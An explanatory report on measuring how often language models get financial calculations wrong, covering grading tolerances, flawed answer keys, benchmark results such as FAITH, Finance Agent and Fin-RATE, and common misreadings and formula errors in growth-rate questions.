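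With two decimal places, the figures are 0.84 and 0.97, and growth is 15.5%, which is still outside a 2% tolerance. Rounding $966 million to $970 million adds only 0.4% to the revenue, but the extra $4 million adds 3% to an increase of $126 million. A rounding error distorts the change from year to year more when that change is small.

Marking 25% as wrong is reasonable when the table gives the exact figures. But sometimes a page gives only rounded revenues, such as "$0.8 billion" and "$1.0 billion". The true revenues could then be from $0.75 to $0.85 billion and from $0.95 to $1.05 billion, so growth could be from about 12% to 40%. A gold answer of 25% with a tolerance of 1% would be far more precise than the page supports.

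### Matching at the coarser precision

In FAITH, Zhang and colleagues remove a figure from a sentence in an annual report, ask a model to restore it, and compare the answer with the original. The tolerance depends on how precisely the two numbers are written. They first convert both numbers to a common scale, so that "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" both become 1,230,000,000. They take each number's precision from its last non-zero digit, which makes 1,230,000 precise to the nearest ten thousand. Then they round both numbers to the coarser of the two precisions and check whether they are equal. They check units separately. If the original is in dollars, the answer must be too, but "$", "USD" and "dollars" all count.

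Rounding the model's answer to the same precision as the original figure suits annual reports, where executives often round figures in the text, and it removes the need for a fixed tolerance. If the original sentence gives growth as 15% and the model calculates 15.04%, the answer is right because both are 15 to the nearest whole percent.

Taken literally, though, the rule is too lenient on round numbers. The last non-zero digit of "20%" is in the tens place, so the comparison is to the nearest ten. A true value of 15% rounds up to 20%, so "20%" counts as a match. An answer of 13% is closer to the true value but fails, because 13% and 15% are compared to the nearest whole percent. Similarly, "$1 billion" would match either of the invented company's revenues, $840 million or $966 million. Models rarely give such round answers after doing a calculation, so the effect on FAITH's results is probably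 small.

### Language models as graders

Numerical rules work badly when the answer is a sentence. *Auditable by Construction* (2026), whose tests include FinanceBench questions, compares exact-match scoring with human review of 30 questions. The reviewers' scores were two to three times as high. One system scored 11% by exact match and 30% by human review, largely because exact matching gave no credit for paraphrases or partly correct answers. The ranking of the systems also changed, but 30 questions are too few to show which system was better.

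An LLM judge is cheaper than a human reviewer and can recognize that "$0.126 billion" and "an increase of 126 million dollars" are the same answer. To test the numerical grader, Wang had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, regrade 120 answers using the same scale conventions. The judge agreed with 90.0% of the grader's "right" verdicts and 93.3% of its "wrong" ones. Most disagreements were over conventions, and the judge's verdicts on these answers changed between runs. Wang estimates that 4–6% of the final labels are wrong, about equally in each direction. This check could not reveal a flaw in the conventions, because the judge and the grader both followed them.

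Judging an answer is much harder without the gold answer. Guan and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the question, the passage and a proposed answer, and asked it to accept or reject the answer. It rejected 333 correct answers on FinQA and 338 on TAT-QA, roughly two thirds of the correct answers in each set. Scores from such a judge are a poor measure of how many answers are right.

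### Wrong and ambiguous gold answers

The FinQA paper includes an example with a doubtful gold answer. The question is "what was the net change in tax positions in 2014?", and the table shows a company's liability for uncertain tax benefits rising from 177,947 to 195,237, an increase of 17,290. The gold program adds 157 for interest and penalties, which the table leaves out, and returns 17,447. But 157 is the balance of interest and penalties at the end of 2014, not the change during the year. That balance was 242 a year earlier, so it fell by 85, and the change including interest and penalties is 17,205.

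Chen and colleagues attribute FinQANet's failure on this question to a lack of financial knowledge. FinQANet's program was wrong because it subtracted one year's increase from another's. But an answer of 17,290 would be 0.9% away from the gold answer, so it would pass with a tolerance of 1% and fail with one of 0.2%, and the stricter tolerance helps only if the answer key is right.

Tang and colleagues made the most thorough corrections. They worked on the test questions that BizBench had taken from FinQA and TAT-QA, which it calls CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA. Eight graduate students checked the questions, two to each, and two holders of the CFA, a professional qualification for financial analysts, settled disagreements. The team corrected wrong answers, reworded questions that were ambiguous or impossible to answer, and then tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the old and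 new versions:

| | From FinQA | From TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 795 | 288 |
| Gold answers corrected | 55 (6.9%) | 19 (6.6%) |
| Questions clarified | 58 (7.3%) | 9 (3.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, old and new score | 61.8%, 85.4% | 89.2%, 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, old and new score | 60.9%, 87.4% | 89.6%, 93.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 gained 26.5 points on the FinQA questions, although Tang and colleagues had corrected or clarified only 14.2% of them. At least 12 points of the gain must therefore come from the other questions. The new tolerance was stricter, so it cannot explain the improvement. The most likely cause is that the team also specified the unit, sign, percentage format and number of decimals. If so, much of what looked like poor reasoning on the original questions was a mismatch in format.

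One of the clarified questions was "What is the change in total cost of revenue between 2019 and 2018?" The cost fell from 51,896 to 48,881, and the gold answer is −5.81, a percentage. An answer of −3,015 would be just as good, and the company's table lists the change both ways, as −3,015 and −6%. A model that copied the −6% would also fail, since it is 3.3% away from the gold answer. The new version specifies the "percentage change" to two decimal places.

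Some questions remain awkward after revision. One originally asked about debt due in 2006, but the table starts with debt due in 2007. The revised question asks for the carrying value of debt due in 2011 "as a percentage", without specifying a percentage of what. The expected answer is 9.562%, the share of total obligations due that year.

*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* reports a review of 100 FinQA errors, 7% of which came from a wrong, incomplete or ambiguous gold answer or question. This is a share of the model's errors, so it is not directly comparable to the 6.9% of all gold answers that Tang and colleagues corrected. For a model that gets 80% of questions right, 7% of errors would be only 1.4% of the dataset. The reviewers may have been more forgiving of the answer key, since they blamed the model for some mismatches in sign and percentage format. A review of errors also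 misses wrong gold answers that the model happened to match.

The same limitation applies to checking answer keys with models. For *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), researchers ran some of the models in advance, reviewed by hand every answer that an LLM judge had marked wrong, and corrected the gold answer where the human annotator had made the mistake. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it misses any that the models share with the annotator.

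There is less evidence about FinanceBench. Its gold answers are often sentences, which makes automatic comparison unreliable. Guan and colleagues used 67 of its questions with ready-made labels and found that four of the 22 answers labeled incorrect contained a value that the gold sentence supported. One answer was 20.0, and the gold sentence gave "approximately $20 billion". Another was −3.0, and the gold sentence described a decline from 24.6% to 21.6%. At least some of these four labels are probably mistaken.

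Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) reports a more basic problem in FinanceBench's public release, which gives the gold answers in two places, with the questions and with the models' results. Of 51 numerical answers that could be compared, 15 differed by a factor of exactly 100, such as "1.9%" in one file and 0.019 in the other. The finding comes from this one web article, but anyone can check it against the public files. The mismatch shouldn't affect the original FinanceBench scores, because people graded those answers and would have recognized the two forms as equal. But a script that used the results files without converting percentages would mark correct answers wrong.

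### Scores near the top

If 6.9% of the gold answers in FinQA's full test set are wrong, that is about 79 of 1,147. A model that answered every question correctly would then score about 93%, unless the tolerance hid some of the errors. The professionals' average of 91.16% is close to that limit, so a model that scores 92% is not necessarily more accurate than they are. A one-point lead between two models is only about 11 questions, far fewer than the 79 or so whose gold answers may be wrong.

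A score well above 93% could mean that the model had learned the question writers' habits, including their mistakes, from FinQA's published training questions. Corrections can also change how models rank. On the original FinQA questions from BizBench, DeepSeek-R1 was 0.9 points behind DeepSeek-V3, but on the corrected ones it was 2.0 points ahead. Errors in the answer key matter much less for large differences, such as the 30 points between FinQANet and the professionals.

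## How often models get these calculations wrong

The best models lose about three marks in ten on the hardest tests of late 2026, which require a model to find the filings itself. In an easier test from 2025, which supplied the tables, the two best models got 4% and 8% of figures wrong. These tests include growth rates, but their results are not error rates for growth rates alone.

Searches in December 2026 found no measured FinQA or TAT-QA score for any model released that year. The DeepSeek scores on Tang and colleagues' corrected questions are from 2025. *AI Trading* (2026) prints scores on FinQA, TAT-QA and FinanceBench for three older models, but labels them "Simulated / Illustrative Data", so they are not measurements.

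### Models that have to find the filing

The most recent scores come from the *Vals Index* (2026), published by Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work. In November 2026, the index listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 69.5% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 60.7% on version 2.1 of the company's Finance Agent test, a successor to the Finance Agent Benchmark of 2025.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) describes version 2, the previous version, in more detail. The model gets a question and six tools, including a search of SEC filings and a calculator, and has two hours to answer. As of October 29, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest of 81 models, at 65.40%. The closest thing to a current score on growth rates comes from one of the nine question categories, which covers revenue growth, compound annual growth rates, leverage ratios and executive pay. The best score in that category was 81.8%, by Gemini 3.7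 Flash.

Three LLM judges mark each answer against a list of weighted checks. An answer that fails an essential check, such as the main figure, scores zero, while one that misses a lesser detail loses only part of its marks. So at most 18.2% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers failed an essential check, and the true share is probably lower. Far fewer answers are perfect. Vals AI gives the best model's share of perfect answers across all categories as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another.

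One question in this category asks whether the health insurer Centene came closer to owing its customers a rebate in 2020 or in 2025. Insurers owe a rebate if they spend less than 80% or 85% of their premiums on medical care, depending on the plan. The model divided 2020 medical costs of $86,264 million by premium revenues of $100,055 million and got 86.22%, just above 85%. The calculation passed every check. Dividing by the filing's larger figure for premium and service revenues would have given 83.11%, which is below 85%.

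Scores are lower on *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a set of 928 questions from 52 finance professionals. The ten models tested could search the web and SEC filings and run Python code, but each got the final answer right on fewer than 45% of the questions. The highest overall score, which includes credit for correct intermediate steps, was 58.8%.

A question about the online education company Udemy shows the difference between the two scores. It asks for next year's growth in recurring revenue under stated assumptions. The model has to take 97% of $527.20 million, add $25 million from new customers, and calculate that the total of $536.38 million is an increase of 1.74%. The final percentage is worth 10 points and the earlier steps are worth 20, so a model could get everything right except the last division and still receive two thirds of the points.

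BigFinanceBench is also a poor guide to how often models get ordinary questions wrong, because it includes only questions that both the in-house agent at Rogo, the company behind the benchmark, and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini had already failed.

### Models that get the text

Small models often fail even to read the right figure. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested ten open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each model was given three pages from a recent filing and asked for a single printed figure, along with a quote of the line containing it. With a plain prompt, accuracy ranged from 17.1% for OLMo-3-7B to 82.7% for Qwen3.5-9B.

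A growth rate needs two such figures. On the main financial statements, Qwen3.5-9B found 94% of current-period figures and 93% of prior-period ones. If the two kinds of error are independent, it would have both figures right 87% of the time, so about one growth rate in eight would be wrong before the model did any arithmetic. Ministral-3-8B found 93% of current figures but only 65% of prior ones, and the same calculation gives a 60% chance of having both right. The models misread somewhat fewer figures than these rates imply, because Nandula also counts an answer as a failure if its quotation can't be verified.

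*CIFQA* (2026) tested larger models on 101 calculation-heavy finance queries in August, with a single prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.66%, Gemini 3 scored 70.30% and GPT-5.3 scored 45.05%. CIFQA's own system, which uses tools for the calculations, scored 95.54%. Most of these scores equal a whole number of correct answers plus a half (83.66% of 101 is 84.5), so the graders apparently gave half marks. The gap of almost 40 points between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 seems too large to reflect ability alone, and differences in answer format may have contributed.

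On *Fin-RATE*, the error rate depends on whether partly correct answers count as errors. Its simplest questions draw on one section of a filing, which the model is given, and some require calculation. GPT-5 with web search got 42.96% of these questions right, while human experts got 92.40%. Of GPT-5's 2,500 answers, 384 were incorrect and 1,036 were "partial", which means factually sound but missing something important. Its error rate is therefore 57% if partial answers count as errors and 15% if they don't. The lower figure seems the better guide for growth rates, since a percentage is rarely partly correct.

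| Test and date | What the model has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2.1, November 2026 | tools, no filing | Claude Fable 5.2 69.5%, GPT-6.2 Astra 60.7% |
| Filing-Evidence (Nandula), November 2026 | three pages, reading only | Qwen3.5-9B 82.7%, OLMo-3-7B 17.1% |
| Finance Agent v2, growth and ratio category, October 2026 | tools, no filing | Gemini 3.7 Flash 81.8% |
| CIFQA, August 2026 | single prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 83.66%, GPT-5.3 45.05% |
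| BigFinanceBench, June 2026 | tools, no filing | best model below 45% on final answers |
| Fin-RATE, single-section questions, 2026 | the right section | GPT-5 with web search 42.96% |

### FAITH: restoring a hidden figure

FAITH is older, but it separates calculations from lookups and tests both on real filings. Zhang and colleagues took the 10-Ks that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024 and picked ten sentences at random from Item 7 of each. They hid a figure and asked models to restore it. For the invented company, the sentence might be "Revenue grew by 15.0% to $966 million", with the 15.0% blanked out. The model receives the tables in Item 7 (about 19 on average), the sentence that introduces each table, and the sentences before and after the one with the gap. It writes out its reasoning and then gives the figure.

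Many hidden figures can't be recovered from the tables. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each one, and kept a figure only if all three thought a model could work it out. That left 2,406 figures from 453 companies, of four types:

- **Direct lookup:** the figure is in a table cell.
- **Comparative calculation:** the model compares one item across periods or categories. Year-over-year growth belongs here, and so do changes in dollars.
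- **Bivariate calculation:** the model combines two items, as in a profit margin.
- **Multivariate calculation:** the model needs three or more items or a series of steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models on this main set and on a pilot set, the 300 figures that their experts had recovered and sorted into types by hand. The table gives the percentage of figures that seven of the models restored correctly:

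| Model | All figures, main set | Comparative, main set (635) | Comparative, pilot set (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 82.6 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 94.0 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.2 | 89.0 | 70.6 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 49.9 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 12.8 | 6.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4's score of 82.6% on comparative figures is probably a misprint. A model's overall score should equal the average of its scores on the four types of figure, weighted by the number of figures in each. This holds to within 0.1 points for the other 15 models, but Claude Sonnet 4's weighted average is 92.2% and its published overall score is 95.6%. That overall score is consistent with the other three type scores only if its comparative score was also about 95.6%, which would mean it got about 4% of comparative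 figures wrong, rather than 17%.

The four types contain 2,386 figures, 20 fewer than the total of 2,406. A figure in the main set gets the type chosen most often by the models that restored it correctly, so a figure that no model restored correctly has no type. The totals add up only if all 16 models failed on the other 20 figures.

Letting successful models assign the types is the weakest part of the design. All 16 models did worse on comparative figures than on lookups in the pilot set, as expected, but nine did better on comparative figures in the main set. Llama 3.1 8B restored about half of the comparative figures in the main set but only four of 58 in the pilot. The pilot covers just nine companies, which may explain part of the difference. But the main set's comparative group may also include many figures that a model could have copied, for example from a percentage-change column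 in the table. The pilot scores probably better reflect small models' ability to calculate growth.

The selection of figures also affects the scores, in both directions. In the pilot, the experts rejected 11 of the 287 figures that all three models had accepted. At that rate, about 92 figures in the main set can't be worked out from the text, and a perfect reader would score about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 is already close to that. But requiring all three models to agree would have dropped 24 of the 300 figures that the experts considered recoverable, and those were presumably among the harder ones. The three models used for selection were also among the 16 tested.

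Zhang and colleagues conclude that complexity separates good models from bad ones, citing the multivariate figures, on which several models scored zero. The main set has only ten of these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro restored nine and Claude Sonnet 4 restored eight. GPT-4.1-mini restored seven and the larger GPT-4.1 only three, which suggests that luck has a large effect on these scores.

Apart from the misprint, the three leading models got 6% to 12% of comparative figures wrong across the two sets. All three date from 2025, and current models probably do better.

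### SECQUE's ratio questions

FAITH gave models a sentence to complete, which often hints at the calculation. *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) uses open questions instead. Experts wrote 565 questions about 45 filings, and 188 of the questions concern ratios. The model receives the relevant pages but has to supply the formula. One question asks how NVIDIA's interest coverage ratio (operating income divided by interest expense) changed from 2023 to 2024. The gold answer calculates 32,972 / 257 = 128.3 for 2024 and 4,224 / 262 = 16.1 for 2023, but doesn't calculate the change.

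Ben Yoash and colleagues tested seven models on 565 questions. GPT-4o got 69% fully right and Llama 3.1 8B got 48%. GPT-4o did best on the ratio questions, but the scores for each question type appear only in a chart, so the exact error rate on ratios is unclear. Ratio questions were harder than questions about a company's risks, which nearly all the models handled well.

GPT-4o also judged the answers, including its own. Ben Yoash and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of financial experts on 124 answers to questions that had divided several automated judges. GPT-4o marked as fully correct 80% of the answers that the experts considered fully correct, and the experts agreed with 90.5% of its "fully correct" verdicts. So on difficult answers, it was more likely to mark a model too low than too high.

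### Why the scores can't be compared

FAITH's 95.6% in 2025 and the Finance Agent's 69.5% in 2026 come from different tasks, so the lower score is not evidence that models got worse. FAITH supplied the tables and kept only figures that three strong models classified as recoverable. For the Finance Agent, Vals AI supplies no filing and chose questions that require several sources. The two tests have no model in common, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the task.

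As the older datasets showed, a lot depends on finding the text, so a complete system's score measures the search as well as the model. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, twenty models averaged 77.9% accuracy, but this fell to 12.0% when the search system failed to find the necessary passage. On Fin-RATE's single-section questions, GPT-5 scored at most 26.2% when it had to work from search results.

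A test can change between versions while keeping its name. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led version 1.1 of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) with 64.37%. It scored 51.51% on version 2, which added a calculator but also had harder questions, tighter numerical tolerances and different grading.

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect accuracy. On the SECQUE benchmark, GPT-4o-mini got 64% of answers fully right with a simple prompt, but 38% with a prompt written specifically for financial analysis, which also made its answers much shorter. The same change lowered GPT-4o's score by only seven percentage points, so the choice of prompt can also change the gap between two models.

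Some of the measured error may come from the test rather than the model. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) examined the practice questions for the FinReason Cup, a contest on financial filings. The organizers had shortened the filings, and in 132 of 332 cases the text no longer contained the fact needed to answer the question, so a model could answer at most 60.24% of the questions from the text it received. The ranked rounds used complete documents and did not have this problem.

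### Forty figures in one report

Suppose an analyst's report needs forty calculated figures, and the model gets each one wrong 5% of the time, close to the best result on FAITH. On average, two of the forty will be wrong. If the errors are independent, so that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all forty are right is

0.95^40 = 0.129

or about 13%. Seven reports in eight would contain at least one wrong figure. With an error rate of 1%, two thirds of reports would be free of errors. For nine reports in ten to be free of errors, the model could get only about one figure in 380 wrong.

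Errors in calculations from filings are probably not independent. If a model misreads the base year's revenue, it will get every growth rate and margin that uses that figure wrong. If the forty figures fall into eight groups of five, and each group has a 5% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right, the chance of a report without errors is 0.95^8, or 66%. The average is still two wrong figures per report, but a report with any errors has at least five.

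## Reading the wrong figure from the filing

When a model takes a wrong figure from the filing, how far off the growth rate is depends largely on whether the model made the same mistake for both years.

### One company, seven wrong growth rates

Suppose the invented company's income statement lists revenue by division above the total. Like many tables in filings, it puts the latest year first:

| $ millions | Latest year | Year before | Two years before |
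|---|---|---|---|
| Division A | 500 | 400 | 320 |
| Division B | 466 | 440 | 380 |
| Total revenue | 966 | 840 | 700 |

Elsewhere, the filing gives fourth-quarter revenue as $260 million, up from $220 million a year earlier. The previous year's annual report gave revenue for that year as $870 million, which included a business the company has since sold. The latest filing excludes that business and restates the figure as $840 million.

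The correct answer is still 15.0%. Each row below applies the correct formula to at least one wrong figure:

| What the model reads | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Division A in both years | (500 − 400) / 400 | 25.0% |
| Division A in the latest year, the total in the year before | (500 − 840) / 840 | −40.5% |
| The total, one column too far to the right in both years | (840 − 700) / 700 | 20.0% |
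| The total, with the earlier figure from two years before | (966 − 700) / 700 | 38.0% |
| The fourth quarter in both years | (260 − 220) / 220 | 18.2% |
| The fourth quarter in the latest year, the full year before | (260 − 840) / 840 | −69.0% |
| The earlier year as first reported | (966 − 870) / 870 | 11.0% |

Anyone who knew the company would question the two large declines. The other answers look reasonable, and three of them are true growth rates for a different part of the business or a different period. Division A grew by 25.0%, fourth-quarter revenue grew by 18.2%, and total revenue grew by 20.0% a year earlier. A model that assumes the columns run in date order from left to right will swap the two totals and report −13.0%.

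Missing a restatement is probably the hardest mistake to spot, because $870 million was correct when the company published it. Companies also restate earlier figures after changing their segments or accounting methods, or to correct errors. A model with only the latest filing is unlikely to make this mistake, but a system that takes each year's revenue from that year's own report can.

### Which scale errors cancel

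If the model reads a table in millions as if it were in thousands, both revenues will be too small by a factor of 1,000. The growth rate doesn't change, because the factor appears in every term and divides out:

(966,000 − 840,000) / 840,000 = 0.150 = 15.0%

A margin or a compound annual growth rate also comes out right as long as every input has the same wrong scale, but a change in dollars would come out as $126 thousand instead of $126 million.

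An error cancels in this way only if it multiplies both figures by the same factor. If the model leaves the same $40 million out of both years' revenue, the increase is still $126 million, but the base falls to $800 million and growth comes out at 15.8%.

Scale errors do the most damage when they affect only one year. Suppose the model takes the earlier revenue from a sentence that gives it as "$0.84 billion" and the later revenue from the table, which is in millions. If it converts neither, it will calculate (966 − 0.84) / 0.84, or growth of 114,900%. If the earlier figure is in millions and the later one in billions, revenue appears to fall by 99.9%. A simple check for absurd values would catch both errors.

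Such a check would have missed one of the FinQANet errors that Chen and colleagues describe. The question asks what percentage of a company's senior credit facility, an agreed amount that it can borrow from banks, is its revolving credit facility. The total is $1.4 billion, and the figure for the revolving part is 945.5, in millions. The gold program converts the total to millions before dividing:

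multiply(1.4, const_1000), divide(945.5, #0)

That gives 945.5 / 1,400, or 67.5%. FinQANet's program has one step:

divide(945.5, const_1000)

FinQANet's answer is 94.6%. It had the right sentences and chose the right constant for converting billions to millions, but it divided by that constant instead of using it to convert the 1.4. If it had skipped the conversion, it would have calculated 945.5 / 1.4, or about 67,500%, which is obviously wrong. The 94.6% looks plausible, although it is off by 27 percentage points.

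In another of these errors, FinQANet chose the wrong figure and the wrong scale when asked how much of its credit lines a company had drawn, in millions. It should have subtracted 554 from 746 to get 192, but it multiplied 554 by a million. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 of FinQANet's errors and attributed 15% to the search for relevant sentences. They attributed half of the rest to a lack of financial knowledge and the other half mainly to numerical reasoning, which includes converting units and matching figures to years.

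Scale errors remained common in much larger models. In FAITH, where models restore a figure hidden from a sentence, Zhang and colleagues found that models often located the right number but gave it the wrong magnitude, such as "$150" for "$150 million". They calculate that correcting this error alone would raise the value accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 37.0% to 57.7%, removing about a third of its errors. But their results table lists the model's value accuracy as 40.9%, and 37.0% as its overall score, which also requires the right unit. Starting from 40.9%, the gain would be about 17 points instead of 21.

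Some of these errors may be careless writing rather than misreading. Llama 3.3 70B gave the right unit, such as dollars or percent, for 95.3% of figures on FAITH's pilot set but only 42.5% on the main set. A model that leaves out so many dollar signs is probably leaving out the word "million" too. The corrected score of 57.7% is also close to the model's 57.0% value accuracy on the pilot set. The correction would raise scores less for growth rates than for dollar amounts, since percentages aren't written with "million".

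### Misreadings in 5,000 annual reports

Companies also file their accounts in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format that software can read directly. According to XBRL US's *XBRL MCP* (2026), the data identify each figure's accounting concept, period and unit, and can break it down by segment. In principle, software then doesn't have to work out which row, column and scale in a table a number belongs to.

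Markelevich (2025), an accounting professor, summarizes a test of this on the website of XBRL US, which promotes the format. He and three colleagues took a random sample of 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023 and asked a language model for 26 measures, such as total assets and current income tax expense. They supplied the accounts as plain text, as HTML (the format of an ordinary web page) and as XBRL. The overall error rates come from Lugo, in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, and subtracting the scale errors gives the last row:

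| Error rate | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the main financial statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Figures in the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| All figures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Scale errors | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |
| All other errors | 10.08% | 9.94% | 9.08% |

XBRL almost eliminated scale errors because it stores amounts in full dollars. The invented company's revenue would appear as 966,000,000, with no "in millions" to overlook. Other errors fell by only about one percentage point, so nearly all of XBRL's overall advantage came from preventing scale errors. The notes may be an exception, because errors there fell by more than 20 points and the published figures don't show how much of that drop came from scale errors.

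For growth rates, the last row matters most, because an error in the scale of a whole table cancels out, but an error from reading the wrong line does not. With HTML, about 10% of figures were wrong for reasons other than scale. About 19% of growth rates would therefore have at least one wrong input if errors in the two years were independent, and about 10% if the same mistake always affected both. XBRL would reduce these percentages only slightly, though it would make changes measured in dollars much more reliable.

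Most of the errors involved figures that were in the filing. The model took the wrong number, confused one line item with another or misread the scale. Invented figures appeared in less than 2% of answers when the model had the filing, according to Lugo, who points out that a wrong number from a real filing might be harder to notice than a made-up one. The model made more mistakes with larger companies and with those that had more segments.

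The first results date from 2025 or earlier, so the differences between formats are probably a better guide to current models than the error rates. Newer models aren't necessarily more accurate, though. When the researchers repeated the test with a later version of Google's Gemini, it made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML.

XBRL also leaves the model to choose the right tag. In an example from XBRL International, which maintains the standard, a user asked a model five times where "revenue increased" and got five different results. The tagging system has several revenue concepts and the question didn't specify one, so the model guessed. A model can also still use a figure from the wrong period. FinLLM Leaderboard's *XBRL Analytics* describes a model that failed to calculate Coca-Cola's 2023 return on assets from XBRL data. One of its mistakes was to pick the wrong context,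 the label that ties a figure to its period and, where relevant, its segment.

### When the model has to find the filing

Searching several filings gives a model more chances to pick the wrong figure. A company's revenue for one year can appear in three successive annual reports, sometimes restated, and in quarterly reports and earnings releases. The search can also return filings from the wrong company. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes a model that used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG, a German staffing company, to assess Amadeus IT Group, a Spanish travel technology company. A growth rate could be calculated correctly from those accounts and still be for the wrong company.

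A question that names the company and year can still be ambiguous. If a company's financial year ends in June, "revenue in 2025" could mean the year to June 2025 or the calendar year. Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval* includes 170 companies whose financial year differs from the calendar year. On these, Claude connected to Daloopa's data scored 88.2%, and the next best general model scored about 42.4%. Daloopa sells that data. The scores also cover every kind of error, so they don't show how many answers used the wrong year.

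*Fin-RATE* gives a better idea of how much searching hurts performance. Its 7,500 questions draw on 2,472 filings, dated 2020 to 2025, from 43 companies. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the questions and answers. Two models then checked them, and people reviewed those that passed and recalculated the numbers. A third of the questions cover one section of one filing, a third cover several companies in the same year, and a third cover one company over several years.

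In the main test, models received all the passages they needed. In a second test, they received the five passages that a search system ranked highest. GPT-5 did much worse in the second test:

| Question type | Average passages needed | Passages supplied | Best search system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One section | 1.0 | 42.96% | 26.2% |
| Several companies | 5.6 | 43.64% | 10.8% |
| One company over several years | 3.0 | 43.52% | 18.8% |

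The two tests were not identical. GPT-5 could also search the web in the main test. The second test used only 500 questions of each type, and its questions on several companies or years needed at most five passages, which should have made it easier. The scores show how much harder the task becomes with a search. They don't measure how often growth rates are wrong, because many questions involve no calculation, such as one about how two companies described the effects of COVID-19.

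Most of the decline came from passages the search never found. For 75.44% of the questions on several companies, it returned none of the necessary evidence. Without that evidence, a model has to decline to answer, guess or use figures from the passages it did receive.

On the multi-year questions, a keyword search found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a search by similarity of meaning. A year is a distinctive keyword, whereas a company often describes its business in much the same words every year. But with reranked results, GPT-5 still answered only 12.4% of these questions correctly after a keyword search and 14.0% after a search by meaning, a difference well within the margin of error.

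*Fin-RATE* sorts errors into 13 types in four groups:

| Group | Error types |
|---|---|
| Search | missing evidence; evidence ranked too low; distracting evidence |
| Generation | hallucination; self-contradiction; excessive inference; failure to combine evidence |
| Finance | numerical precision; units and scales; wrong period; wrong formula or arithmetic |
| Understanding | misunderstood question; poor use of a long context |

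In *Fin-RATE*, wrong-row errors mostly belong under "misunderstood question", which includes answering about the wrong measure or company. Wrong-year errors have their own type. When the models had all the necessary passages, wrong-year errors made up 5.03% of the error labels on multi-year questions, a higher share than on any other question type. One answer can have several labels, because *Fin-RATE* keeps every label that any of its three LLM judges assigned. The most common label on multi-year questions, at 35.38%, was for misunderstanding what the question wanted, often by summarizing each year instead of describing the change between years.

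In one answer about two companies' finances, a model credited the water company Cadiz with the other company's improvement in liquidity and mixed 2021 data into an analysis of 2020. In another, about a company's revenue by region, the model found both percentages it needed, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years and so reported a rise of five percentage points instead of a fall.

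## Applying the wrong formula

A model can find both revenue figures and still report the wrong growth rate by using the wrong formula. Checking the revenue figures against the filing won't reveal the error, because both are correct.

### Wrong formulas for the same two figures

The invented company's revenue rose from $840 million to $966 million. Several simple mistakes turn those figures into a different growth rate:

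| What the model does | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | (966 − 840) / 840 | 15.0% |
| Uses the later value as the base | (966 − 840) / 966 | 13.0% |
| Reverses the order of subtraction | (840 − 966) / 840 | −15.0% |
| Gives the ratio as the growth rate | 966 / 840 | 115% |
| Uses the average of both values as the base | (966 − 840) / 903 | 14.0% |

The 13.0% and 14.0% look as plausible as the right answer. The later revenue is 115% of the earlier revenue, so that figure is wrong only when the model labels it growth.

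Using the later value as the base produces a larger error when growth is fast. If revenue doubles, growth is 100%, but this formula gives 50%. If revenue grows by 2.0%, the formula gives 1.96%, which a grader with a 2% tolerance would accept. A model that always used the wrong base could therefore do well on a test full of slow-growing companies.

Now suppose that the rise from $840 million to $966 million took three years, and the question asks for annual growth. Dividing 15.0% by three gives 5.0% a year. The compound rate is lower:

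(966 / 840)^(1/3) − 1 = 0.048 = 4.8%

At 5.0% a year, revenue would have reached $972 million. The gap is small here, but if revenue doubles over ten years, simple division gives 10% a year, while the compound rate is 7.2%. In the three-year example, a model that counts the four annual figures instead of the three years between them will take the fourth root and answer 3.6%.

### Zero and negative bases

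Percentage change works properly only with a positive base. It is undefined when the earlier value is zero, as *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) points out, and negative values need care. Revenue is rarely negative, but profit often is. If a company goes from a loss of $20 million to a profit of $10 million, the usual formula gives:

(10 − (−20)) / (−20) = 30 / (−20) = −150%

The company did $30 million better, but the answer looks like a collapse. A profit of $20 million that turns into a loss of $10 million gives −150% too. One common fix is to drop the minus sign from the base:

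| Earlier result ($ millions) | Later result ($ millions) | Usual formula | Minus sign dropped from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 10 | −150% | 150% |
| −2 | 10 | −600% | 600% |
| −20 | −30 | 50% | −50% |
| 20 | −10 | −150% | −150% |

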